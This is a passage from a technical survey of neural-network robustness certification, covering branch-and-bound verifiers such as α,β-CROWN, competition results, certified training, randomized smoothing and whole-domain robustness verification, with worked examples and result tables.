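Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the inputs into cases. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and bounds the output separately for inputs where $z$ is positive and inputs where it is negative. The chosen ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation. The verifier keeps splitting any case that lacks a positive bound, and the proof is complete when every case has one.

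At radius 0.4, splitting once on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ gives the exact minimum, because within this ball the margin is linear on each side of the split, with a minimum of 0.7 on both. The same split also certifies radius 0.7. The lower bound is then 0.1 where $x_1 - x_2$ is positive, using the line with $\alpha = 1$ for $h_1$, and 0.5 in the other case, using $\alpha = 0$.

| Method | Lower bound at radius 0.4 | Lower bound at radius 0.7 | Certifies all radii below |
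|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.375 |
| One linear relaxation, best slope | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| One split on $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

The last radius is the true limit. A verifier that used only intervals would report half the robustness that the network has.

The choice of which neuron to split also matters. Suppose the verifier splits on $x_1 + x_2$ first at radius 0.7. In the negative case, $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ and $x_2 \ge -0.2$ together imply $x_1 \le 0.2$. Likewise, $x_2 \le 0.2$, so the box shrinks to $[-0.2, 0.2] \times [-0.2, 0.2]$, and recomputing the linear relaxation on this box gives a lower bound of 0.1. In the positive case, the relaxation is $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.1$, and its minimum over the original box is $-0.5$, at $(-0.2, -0.2)$. But that point violates the condition $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$ that defines the case. The verifier can use this condition by subtracting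 $\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ from the relaxation for some $\beta \ge 0$, which keeps the bound valid wherever the condition holds. With $\beta = 0.5$, the bound rises to $-0.3$, which is still too low, so this case needs a second split.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, takes its name from these two adjustable quantities. It has won the yearly verification competition every year since 2021. It runs on graphics processors, which bound many cases at once. Kaulen and colleagues describe a 2025 addition, Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of the input box that a case has ruled out, much as in the negative case above. Clip-and-Verify cut the running time by more than half on one family of control problems. Wang and Tsiotras use the same kind of splitting to bound a probability instead of a minimum.

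### Why no method is fast on every network

With $k$ unstable neurons, there are up to $2^k$ combinations of signs. Once the verifier has fixed every sign, the network is linear and its minimum is routine to calculate, so branch and bound on a ReLU network always finishes in principle. For $k = 100$, however, there can be about $10^{30}$ combinations. Good bounds can let the verifier close most branches early, but this is not guaranteed.

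*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) cites the 2017 paper on the solver Reluplex and later work by Sälzer and Lange for the underlying obstacle, which is computational hardness. Deciding whether some input in a box makes a ReLU network violate a simple condition is NP-complete, and computing the exact minimum of the margin is NP-hard. Solutions to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly (here, by running the network once on a counterexample), and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be rewritten as any NP-complete problem. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves all instances of such a problem in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

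The difficulty arises because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula made of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$". Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. The expression $x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$ is zero when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring the sum of these expressions to be at most zero forces every input to be 0 or 1. For the clause above, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3)$ is then 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes both the first sum and the sum of the clause expressions zero. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution.

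The competition includes a benchmark based on this idea, SAT ReLU, which uses 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the thirteen tools entered in 2026 solved all of them. Because the problem is NP-hard, no tool can be guaranteed to be fast on every instance, but many instances are easy. Difficulty also depends on how the weights represent a function. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

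### Exact solvers and tighter relaxations

Reluplex is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a type of solver that combines logical search with arithmetic. Such a solver splits each ReLU into two cases: either $z \ge 0$ and $h = z$, or $z \le 0$ and $h = 0$. It tries combinations of cases and checks whether the resulting linear conditions allow a counterexample. NeuralSAT, a modern tool of this type, also records contradictory combinations and avoids every later combination that contains one.

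Mixed-integer programming expresses the same alternative with a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u a, \qquad h \le z - l(1 - a).$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $h = z$, and $a = 0$ forces $h = 0$. With $a$ restricted to these two values, a general-purpose optimiser can find the exact minimum of the margin. If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the four conditions reduce to the triangle under the upper line, and in the running example the minimum drops from 0.7 back to 0.3. The optimiser closes this gap by branching on $a$, so it also performs branch and bound on neuron signs. α,β-CROWN uses such an optimiser for smaller networks, after computing tight values of $l$ and $u$.

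Semidefinite relaxations, which Raghunathan and colleagues applied to robustness in 2018, tighten the bound without splitting. A ReLU satisfies $h \ge 0$, $h \ge z$ and $h(h - z) = 0$. The relaxation replaces each product of two unknowns with an entry of a matrix and requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues. This accounts for how neurons vary together, which a separate triangle for each neuron cannot do. But the matrix has a row for every neuron, so the computation required rises steeply with the size of the network.

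*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) tests a form of quadratic constraint that takes less computation and compares it with α,β-CROWN on small convolutional networks. On one CIFAR-10 network at radius 1/255, the new method certified 50% of 200 images and α,β-CROWN certified 49%, a difference of two images, while 51% withstood an attack. At 2/255, all three figures were 39.5%. Across the CIFAR-10 experiments, the new method took about 305 seconds per image, compared with 120 for α,β-CROWN. For now, splitting with loose, fast bounds remains the more practical way to get an exact answer.

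### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The organisers of the verification competition run every tool on rented machines that cost the same. An instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related instances whose time limits should add up to no more than six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time earns nothing. Answering raises a tool's expected score only if the answer has more than a 15/16 chance of being correct. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

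The 2025 competition had 16 regular benchmarks and nine in an extended track. α,β-CROWN came first and decided 2,575 instances, proving 1,493 and refuting 1,082. NeuralSAT came second.

In July 2026 the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, deciding 3,164 instances (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second and decided 56 fewer. Eight of the thirteen tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

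| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters in the network | Seconds per instance | Instances | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 20 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 1,200 on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

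A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every instance for VGGNet-16, an image classifier nearly two thousand times larger than the vision transformers, though some of those instances allow changes to only a single pixel. Linear bounds are looser on transformers than on ReLU networks because transformers combine their values in more complicated ways.

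The 94% is a rate on the competition's benchmarks, which doesn't mean that a verifier can settle 94% of the questions a user might ask. Participants vote on which benchmarks count, and the proposers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks removed images that simple bounds could certify. The effect shows in the results of SuperSimple, an entrant that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It proved no CIFAR-100 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On a malware-detection benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 121. Over the whole track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, most of the winner's total, but only 544 proofs, though it took part in fewer benchmarks. A plain attack is therefore enough to refute most false properties, but many of the true ones in these benchmarks need branch and bound.

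### Training a network to be certified

Certified training adapts the network to the verifier. Ordinary training lowers a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of error, at each training input. For robustness one would like to lower the largest loss in the whole ball, but computing that is as hard as exact verification. There are two substitutes, one on each side of the true value:

$$\mathcal{L}(\text{scores at } x_{\text{adv}}) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \mathcal{L}(\text{scores at } x') \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(\text{worst scores that the bounds allow}).$$

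Adversarial training uses the left-hand side, where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is an input found by an attack. It makes attacks harder, but verifiers usually cannot certify the resulting networks in a reasonable time. Certified training uses the right-hand side, so each training step improves the computed bounds.

Suppose the weight on $h_2$ in the two-input network is adjustable, so that $m = h_1 - w h_2 + 0.5$. The interval lower bound on $m$ over the ball of radius 0.4 is then $0.7 - 0.8w$. Training on this bound lowers $w$ from 1, and once $w$ is below 0.875, intervals alone certify the ball. The network loses no accuracy in this example because A is the correct answer everywhere. But a realistic network must respond very differently to similar inputs to tell classes apart, and certified training suppresses some of these differences.

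Interval bounds are the loosest, yet training with them produces the best networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to smoothness, because interval bounds change more gradually with the weights than tighter relaxations do, which suits gradient-based training. Training on intervals alone greatly reduces standard accuracy, however, so recent methods combine the two sides of the inequality, the attack loss and the interval loss. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. SABR propagates intervals only through a small box around a point found by an attack. Its training loss is therefore not a true upper bound, but the certificates remain valid because a verifier computes them afterwards on the full ball.

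The best recent results for networks trained on interval bounds are as follows. Tiny ImageNet is a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.52% | 94.00% | Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
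| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 39.75% | 30.67% | Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos |

Networks trained only for accuracy get well over 90% on CIFAR-10, so training for even the smaller of the two radii lowers ordinary accuracy by roughly ten points. At 8/255, progress has nearly stopped. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos carefully chose the training settings for the original interval method, introduced in 2018, and obtained 35.35%, almost the same as the best figure. They found that researchers commonly choose these settings using the test images, and did the same to keep their results comparable. When they used separate images, the results were consistently worse. The MNIST and Tiny ImageNet figures therefore somewhat overestimate performance on new images, and the CIFAR-10 figures may as well, since they come from networks trained with the same software.

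The verifier's effect on certified accuracy varies with the radius. For an earlier MTL-IBP network at 2/255, CROWN alone certified 51.35% of the test images, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%. For the corresponding network at 8/255, branch and bound raised the figure only from 34.64% to 35.44%, because training had already made CROWN's bounds nearly tight.

The 66.04% in the table is also only a lower bound, because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on another 6.58% of the images after 1,000 seconds each. A wider version of the same network had higher ordinary accuracy, 85.37%, but a certified accuracy of only 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. The true share of robustly correct images could be as high as 72.6% for the first network and 74.6% for the second, so it isn't known which is more robust.

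### Variation between random seeds

Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Le and Cao studied how much this randomness affects certificates. They used the ten MNIST networks discussed earlier, which had a wide spread at radius 0.007, and ten more trained on the images of frost on Mars. All had the same small architecture. Le and Cao ran α,β-CROWN on each network for the first 100 test images at several radii.

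| Networks | Standard deviation of accuracy | Radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.057 points | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.057 points | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.057 points | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.198 points | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.198 points | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

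Much of the MNIST spread arises because the certified share falls steeply as the radius grows, by about 30 percentage points per 0.001 on average. Two networks whose limits differ by only 0.001 can therefore have very different certified shares at a fixed radius between those limits. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii, rather than one, would show this steep decline.

Le and Cao also list eleven papers that report improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 points, none with a confidence interval, and argue that variation as large as they found makes such gains unconvincing. This argument is weaker than their measurements, because their twenty networks had ordinary training, not certified training. When Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos repeated certified training with three seeds per method, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points. Three seeds are few, but 0.5 points is far below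 29. Gains of several points between methods of certified training are therefore probably real, while the difference between 35.35% and 35.49% at radius 8/255 could easily be due to chance. For an ordinarily trained network, however, the result for one set of weights is still a poor guide to the result of the next training run.

### Fast, exact or retrained

The choice of method depends largely on whether the user may change the weights. If the network has to stay as it is, it makes sense to start with an attack, which refutes most false properties with little computation. Linear bounds come next, followed by branch and bound for the properties that are still undecided. Long time limits add little. In the experiments of Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos on CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the time spent verifying the MTL-IBP networks from 1,311 hours to 208 and didn't change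 the ranking of the best trade-offs. A user who needs an answer about one particular input may still have reason to wait, because a timeout gives no guarantee for that input.

If the first certificates reach only a tiny radius, more computation is unlikely to increase it much, and retraining is the better option. On MNIST, the ordinary networks of Le and Cao lost most of their certificates by radius 0.008, while certified training gives certificates for 94% of test images at radius 0.3 and lowers ordinary accuracy by about one point. On CIFAR-10, certified training at radius 2/255 lowers ordinary accuracy by about ten points and still leaves a third of the test images without a certificate.

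## Certifying a single input by adding random noise

Bound propagation follows a set of inputs through every layer, and on large networks its bounds become loose or slow to compute. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network many times on noisy copies of one input. In the survey by Li and colleagues, every method that had scaled to ImageNet used randomized smoothing. However, the certificate applies to a new classifier built from the network rather than to the network itself, and it holds only with a stated confidence.

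### From noisy copies to a radius

Write $f(x)$ for the class that the network, here called the base network, predicts. Cohen and colleagues define the smoothed classifier as

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

where each coordinate of the noise $\varepsilon$ is an independent normal draw with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose that class A comes up with probability at least $p > 1/2$ around $x$, and that an attacker then moves $x$ by $\delta$. The noise is now centred on $x + \delta$, and $g$ still returns A as long as A keeps a probability above 1/2.

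The proof assumes nothing about $f$ except $p$, so it has to allow for the worst possible $f$. At a point $z$, the density of the shifted noise divided by that of the original noise is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (z - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far $z$ lies in the direction of $\delta$. The classifier that loses the most probability therefore outputs A on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and another class beyond it. For A to have probability $p$ before the move, this boundary must lie at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. After the move, A has probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$. This exceeds 1/2 exactly when

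$$\|\delta\| < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

A probability of 0.841 gives a radius of $\sigma$, and 0.977 gives $2\sigma$. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii. This radius cannot be increased without knowing more about $f$, because the flat-boundary classifier attains the bound.

### What 100,000 samples can certify

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They draw 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common class, then 100,000 fresh ones to count how often the network predicts that class. A standard binomial bound (Clopper–Pearson) turns the count into a lower bound on $p$ that is too high with probability at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001. If the lower bound is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains.

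Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower bound is only $0.001^{1/100000} \approx 0.99993$, and the certified radius is $3.81\sigma$. A network that always gave the same answer would have an infinite true radius but get the same certified radius. The limit is $3.20\sigma$ with 10,000 copies and $4.35\sigma$ with a million. Larger radii therefore require more noise, which also obscures the image. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had an ordinary accuracy of 67% with $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0.

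*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) eases this trade-off by choosing $\sigma$ separately for each input. The formula fails if an attacker can change $\sigma$, so the method uses a second smoothed classifier to choose $\sigma$ and certifies that the choice stays constant near the input. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, and their error probabilities add up. In the ImageNet experiments, certified accuracy rose by a relative 8.6% at radius 0.5 and 17.1% at radius 1.0. On CIFAR-10, the second classifier added about 60% to the computation needed for each prediction.

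We apply the two-input network's formulas outside the square as well, because noise can move an input out of it. The network fails wherever $x_2 \le -1/4$ and $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1/2$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, about 0.12% of the noisy copies of $(0.5, 0.5)$ fall in this region. The exact probability would give a radius of 0.76. A typical run with 100,000 copies misclassifies about 120 of them and gives a radius of 0.74, while a run with 1,000 copies and one error gives 0.59.

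### The base network gets no certificate

The failing region of the two-input network is a 135° wedge with its tip at $(1/4, -1/4)$. Noise centred on the tip is equally likely to go in any direction, so it lands in the wedge with probability $135/360 = 3/8$. The smoothed classifier therefore returns A at the tip with $p = 5/8$, which gives a radius of 0.08 for $\sigma = 0.25$. The base network misclassifies the point $(0.28, -0.28)$, which lies within that radius. The certificate is still true because it covers only the smoothed classifier.

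Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input for each prediction. Cohen and colleagues use a statistical test that abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can lower the probability of the top class to barely above 1/2, making the system abstain much more often. The certificate still rules out a wrong answer, up to the error rate of the test, but it doesn't rule out abstention.

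Heavy noise can also produce large but uninformative radii. With $\sigma = 10$, the smoothed version of the two-input network has exact radii above 2 throughout the square, but only because it returns A for every input there. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) recommends always reading certified accuracy together with ordinary accuracy, since a constant classifier can certify all its correct predictions at any radius.

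### How many certificates are false

An error probability of 0.001 applies to each input separately, so running the procedure on 10,000 inputs can produce up to ten false certificates on average, with no indication of which ones are false. The true average may be lower, because the smoothed classifier may still be constant within the stated radius even when the estimate of $p$ is too high.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops deterministic certificates for very large networks, argues that even this error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and that reducing it takes far more samples. The first objection is correct by definition, but the second is weaker because the number of samples grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. To have 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are true, one can set $\alpha$ to $10^{-7}$ for each. With 100,000 samples, this lowers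 the largest possible radius from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.60\sigma$. Keeping it at $3.81\sigma$ would take about 2.3 times as many samples.

### Noise around an input is not the input distribution

The probability $p$ concerns noisy copies of one input, whereas $\eta$ concerns inputs drawn from a distribution. The two-input network is right on 99.88% of the noisy copies of $(0.5, 0.5)$ but on only 78.9% of inputs drawn uniformly from the square. A claim about $\eta$ therefore needs a random sample of inputs, no matter how many noisy copies are used to estimate $p$.

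Cohen and colleagues note that natural images and their noisy copies hardly overlap as distributions, so a network trained only on clean images may not classify the noisy ones correctly. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ moves it a Euclidean distance of about 97, whereas the certified radius is often 0.5.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, measured how training the base network on noisy images affects certification on ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.5$. Standard smoothing certified 45.4% of images at radius 0.5 with this training and 0.2% without it. The theorem holds for any base network, but few networks get useful radii without this training.

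### Denoisers and the present state of ImageNet results

An alternative to retraining is to clean up each noisy copy before classifying it. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) places a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form a base network.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the special denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise. A diffusion model takes as input an image scaled by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ with noise of variance $1 - \alpha_t$, where $t$ indexes the noise level. The method finds the $t$ for which $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t = \sigma^2$, scales the noisy image to match and runs the denoiser once. Image generation normally takes many small denoising steps, but here a single step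 gave higher accuracy than many. Carlini and colleagues say this is likely because each further step adds fresh noise and destroys information about the original image.

The denoiser's output is the clean image plus $\sigma$ times the error in its noise estimate, so the classifier receives images that differ slightly from its training data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) searches for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising and trains the classifier on the resulting denoised images. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) drops the separate denoiser and trains one network to give similar internal representations to an image at different noise levels.

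| ImageNet | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1.0 | Ordinary accuracy | Test images | Noisy copies per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 67% | 500 | 100,000 |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 82.8% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 77.4% | 500 | 100,000 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 79% | 100 | 10,000 |

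The ordinary accuracies were measured at the noise level that suits small radii. The 74% is the highest figure at radius 0.5, but it comes from 100 images and has a sampling error of about 4 points, so it may be no better than the 71.1% from 2022. Overall, the best systems certify a little over 70% of images at this radius, with an ordinary accuracy of about 80%. Diffusion methods still led on ImageNet in 2026. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) outperformed the other methods it compared there and ran 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion methods.

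In 2019, computing a certificate took 110 seconds on one graphics processor, and predicting from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds. On newer hardware, Lei and colleagues needed 101 seconds per certificate, which works out to about 0.1 seconds per 100-copy prediction. They timed their own version of the 2022 diffusion method at 232 seconds for 10,000 copies, or 2.3 seconds per 100-copy prediction. A variant with several denoising steps and repeated votes took 52 minutes per certificate.

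Faster methods need to be checked for what they sample. Lin and colleagues cut the time per ImageNet certificate from 123.5 seconds to 10.8 by approximating the network as linear near the input and drawing samples from a fitted distribution. Their confidence bound therefore applies to the fitted distribution, not to the network under noise. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, they report 81.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for a network trained without noise, which requires $p \ge 0.84$ on each certified image. They report 0.8% for standard smoothing, which samples the network directly, on networks trained the same way. If the two figures describe the same network, nearly all of the fast method's lower bounds at that radius are wrong.

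### The maximum norm in high dimension

Smoothing with normal noise certifies a Euclidean ball. In $d$ dimensions, a ball of radius $R$ contains every change of at most $R/\sqrt{d}$ per coordinate, so the certified radius in the maximum norm is $R/\sqrt{d}$. For the input $(0.5, 0.5)$ in the two-input network, the Euclidean radius of 0.74 gives a maximum-norm radius of 0.52, whereas bound propagation with one split certified 0.75 for the base network.

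The loss is much greater for images. On ImageNet, a radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to a third of one brightness step out of 255 per pixel. Certifying 8/255 would require a Euclidean radius of 12.2. Even if the network gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, $\sigma$ would have to be 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, so 2/255 corresponds to a manageable radius of 0.43, while 8/255 requires 1.74.

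A better proof cannot remove this limit, because Cohen and colleagues show that for any move longer than $R$, some base network has the same class probabilities but a smoothed prediction that changes. Changing the type of noise does not avoid the problem either. Lin and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Blum, Dick and colleagues proved that certifying a fixed maximum-norm radius for all base networks requires the noise on nearly every pixel to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, but this only offsets the growth in the noise required.

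### When to choose smoothing

Smoothing is the natural choice for a large image classifier when the threat is a small Euclidean change and the user can run the network many times per prediction. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the certificate depends on the network only through $p$, so smoothing does not need access to the weights. Smoothing can also outperform other methods on networks small enough for them to handle. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared it with a bound-based method from 2018 on the same small architecture, and smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest Euclidean radii.

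Bound propagation is preferable when the specification is a box, as with the flight states in ACAS Xu, or when the maximum-norm radius is large for the dimension. It is also preferable when the guarantee must be certain or must cover the network itself. Its extra computation happens during the proof, and each later prediction needs only one run of the network, which matters on small devices. Lin and colleagues found that one standard smoothing certificate for a CIFAR-10 image took 691 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, using a compact network designed for such hardware.

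## Certifying every input in a domain

Bound propagation and smoothing both certify individual inputs chosen in advance. A whole-domain guarantee would also cover inputs that nobody has seen. The obvious version requires local robustness at every input, but if the domain is connected, only a constant classifier can meet it. Any two inputs can be joined by a path inside the domain, with points marked along it at most $\epsilon$ apart. Each point lies in the $\epsilon$-ball around the previous one, so all of them, including the two inputs, must share a class.

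The two-input network shows where this fails for a classifier that isn't constant. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ in the maximum norm, the straight line from $(0.5, 0.5)$, in class A, to $(0.6, -0.6)$, in class B, divides into eleven steps of length $\epsilon$. The class changes on the eighth step, as $x_2$ goes from $-0.2$ to $-0.3$.

### Where to allow the class to change

Katz, Barrett and colleagues avoided the problem in 2017 by limiting how far each score may move, instead of requiring the class to stay the same. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* objects that such a limit doesn't determine whether the class changes. But if no score can move by $\tau$ or more, the class can't change for any input whose two highest scores differ by at least $2\tau$.

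The same paper builds this idea into the definition by requiring robustness only where the network's confidence is at least $\delta$. Confidence here means the gap between the highest score and the next one, not a statistical confidence level. The task is then to find the smallest $\delta$ for which the property holds. In the two-input network, moving each input by at most $\epsilon$ changes the gap by at most $2\epsilon$, so for $\epsilon = 0.1$ every prediction with a gap above 0.2 is robust.

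A network can also abstain near the decision boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, adds an output $\bot$ for abstaining and requires that any two inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other get the same class unless at least one gets $\bot$. A network meets this requirement if it outputs a class only where it has a certificate of radius $\epsilon/2$. If two inputs within $\epsilon$ of each other both get a class, their midpoint lies in both certified balls, so the classes must be the same.

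If the two-input network abstains whenever its gap is at most 0.2, it assigns the same class to any two accepted inputs within 0.2 of each other. It abstains on 11.25% of the square and misclassifies another 15.8% with a gap above 0.2. The property still holds despite these errors because it concerns only stability.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) brings the two approaches close together. Its definition ignores a change of class if the new prediction has low confidence. In the two-input network, this lowers the threshold from $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, because a violation now requires the margin to fall from above $\delta$ to below $-\delta$.

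### Two copies of one network

A violation of any of these properties is a pair of inputs, so the verifier has to treat both as unknown. The usual encoding uses two copies of the network with the same weights, feeds $x$ to one and $x'$ to the other, and requires $\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon$. Boetius and Leue add a small hand-built network that generates the pairs and another that tests the outputs. The result is a single network with a single input box, which an ordinary verifier such as α,β-CROWN can process. They left experiments to future work.

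This encoding takes more computation to solve because every unstable neuron now appears twice. In the ball of radius 0.4 around $(0.5, 0.5)$, only one neuron of the two-input network is unstable, which gives two cases. Over the whole square, both neurons are unstable in both copies, which gives up to sixteen cases.

Replacing the small input region with the whole domain loosens the bounds just as much. The margin ranges from $-1.5$ to 2.5 over the whole square, so bounding each copy separately shows only that two margins differ by at most 4, however close the inputs are.

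Verifiers recover some of the lost precision by bounding the differences between the copies. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the values entering each ReLU differ by at most 0.2 between the copies. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the margins differ by at most 0.4. Bounding each ReLU's output difference between two straight lines, as the verifier RaVeN does, lowers the margin bound to 0.3. Splitting into four cases by the signs of both input differences gives the exact bound, 0.2.

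### What whole-domain verifiers have achieved

Katz and colleagues found whole-domain verification infeasible with the tools available in 2017. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) introduces VHAGaR, a verifier that handles image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons. VHAGaR encodes both copies of the network as a mixed-integer program and maintains lower and upper bounds on the smallest valid $\delta$. These bounds are valid whenever the user stops the program.

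VHAGaR saves work by looking for neurons that must behave alike in both copies. For example, if the perturbation blackens one square of an image, any neuron that doesn't depend on that square has the same value in both. VHAGaR also runs an attack that searches for inputs that the network classifies confidently but that have adversarial examples, which raises the lower limit quickly. Without these two additions, the solver took 78.6 times as long.

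With three hours per problem, VHAGaR's limits were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, an older verifier that VHAGaR's developers adapted for the comparison. The results below are for changes to every pixel and give $\delta$ as a percentage of the largest score gap any input can produce, averaged over pairs of classes.

| Network | Neurons | Radius | Limits on smallest valid $\delta$ | Largest gap on a dataset image | Minutes |
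|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% | 3.9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% | 0.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% | 180 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% | 166 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 42% | 4.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59% | 46% | 178 |

At radius 0.1, even the lower limit on the threshold exceeds the gap on the most confident dataset image. So on average over class pairs, the guarantee covers no real digit at that radius, and a faster solver would not change this. At radius 0.05, the largest network's threshold is well below the gap on its most confident digits, so the guarantee covers some of them. Marabou's upper limits in these tests were all above 100%, so they are vacuous.

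Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, measure confidence by the highest softmax probability instead. Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Marabou cannot represent it exactly, so they approximate it, with an error of up to

$$\frac{n-2}{(\sqrt{n-1}+1)^2}$$

for $n$ classes, plus a small term. The formula gives 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.5 for ten. Their soundness theorem also needs an approximate confidence above 0.5, so with ten classes it could certify only predictions with a probability above 1. They therefore restrict the method to between two and five classes.

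The tested networks have up to 50 neurons and work on tabular data. For one that rates credit risk, the verifier showed in 45 seconds that no prediction with confidence above 0.75 changes class. Another test checked the fairness of a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. With a required confidence of 0.99, the verifier took 26 seconds to find two people who differed in ethnicity and received different predictions. At 0.999, it took 171 minutes to prove that no such pair exists.

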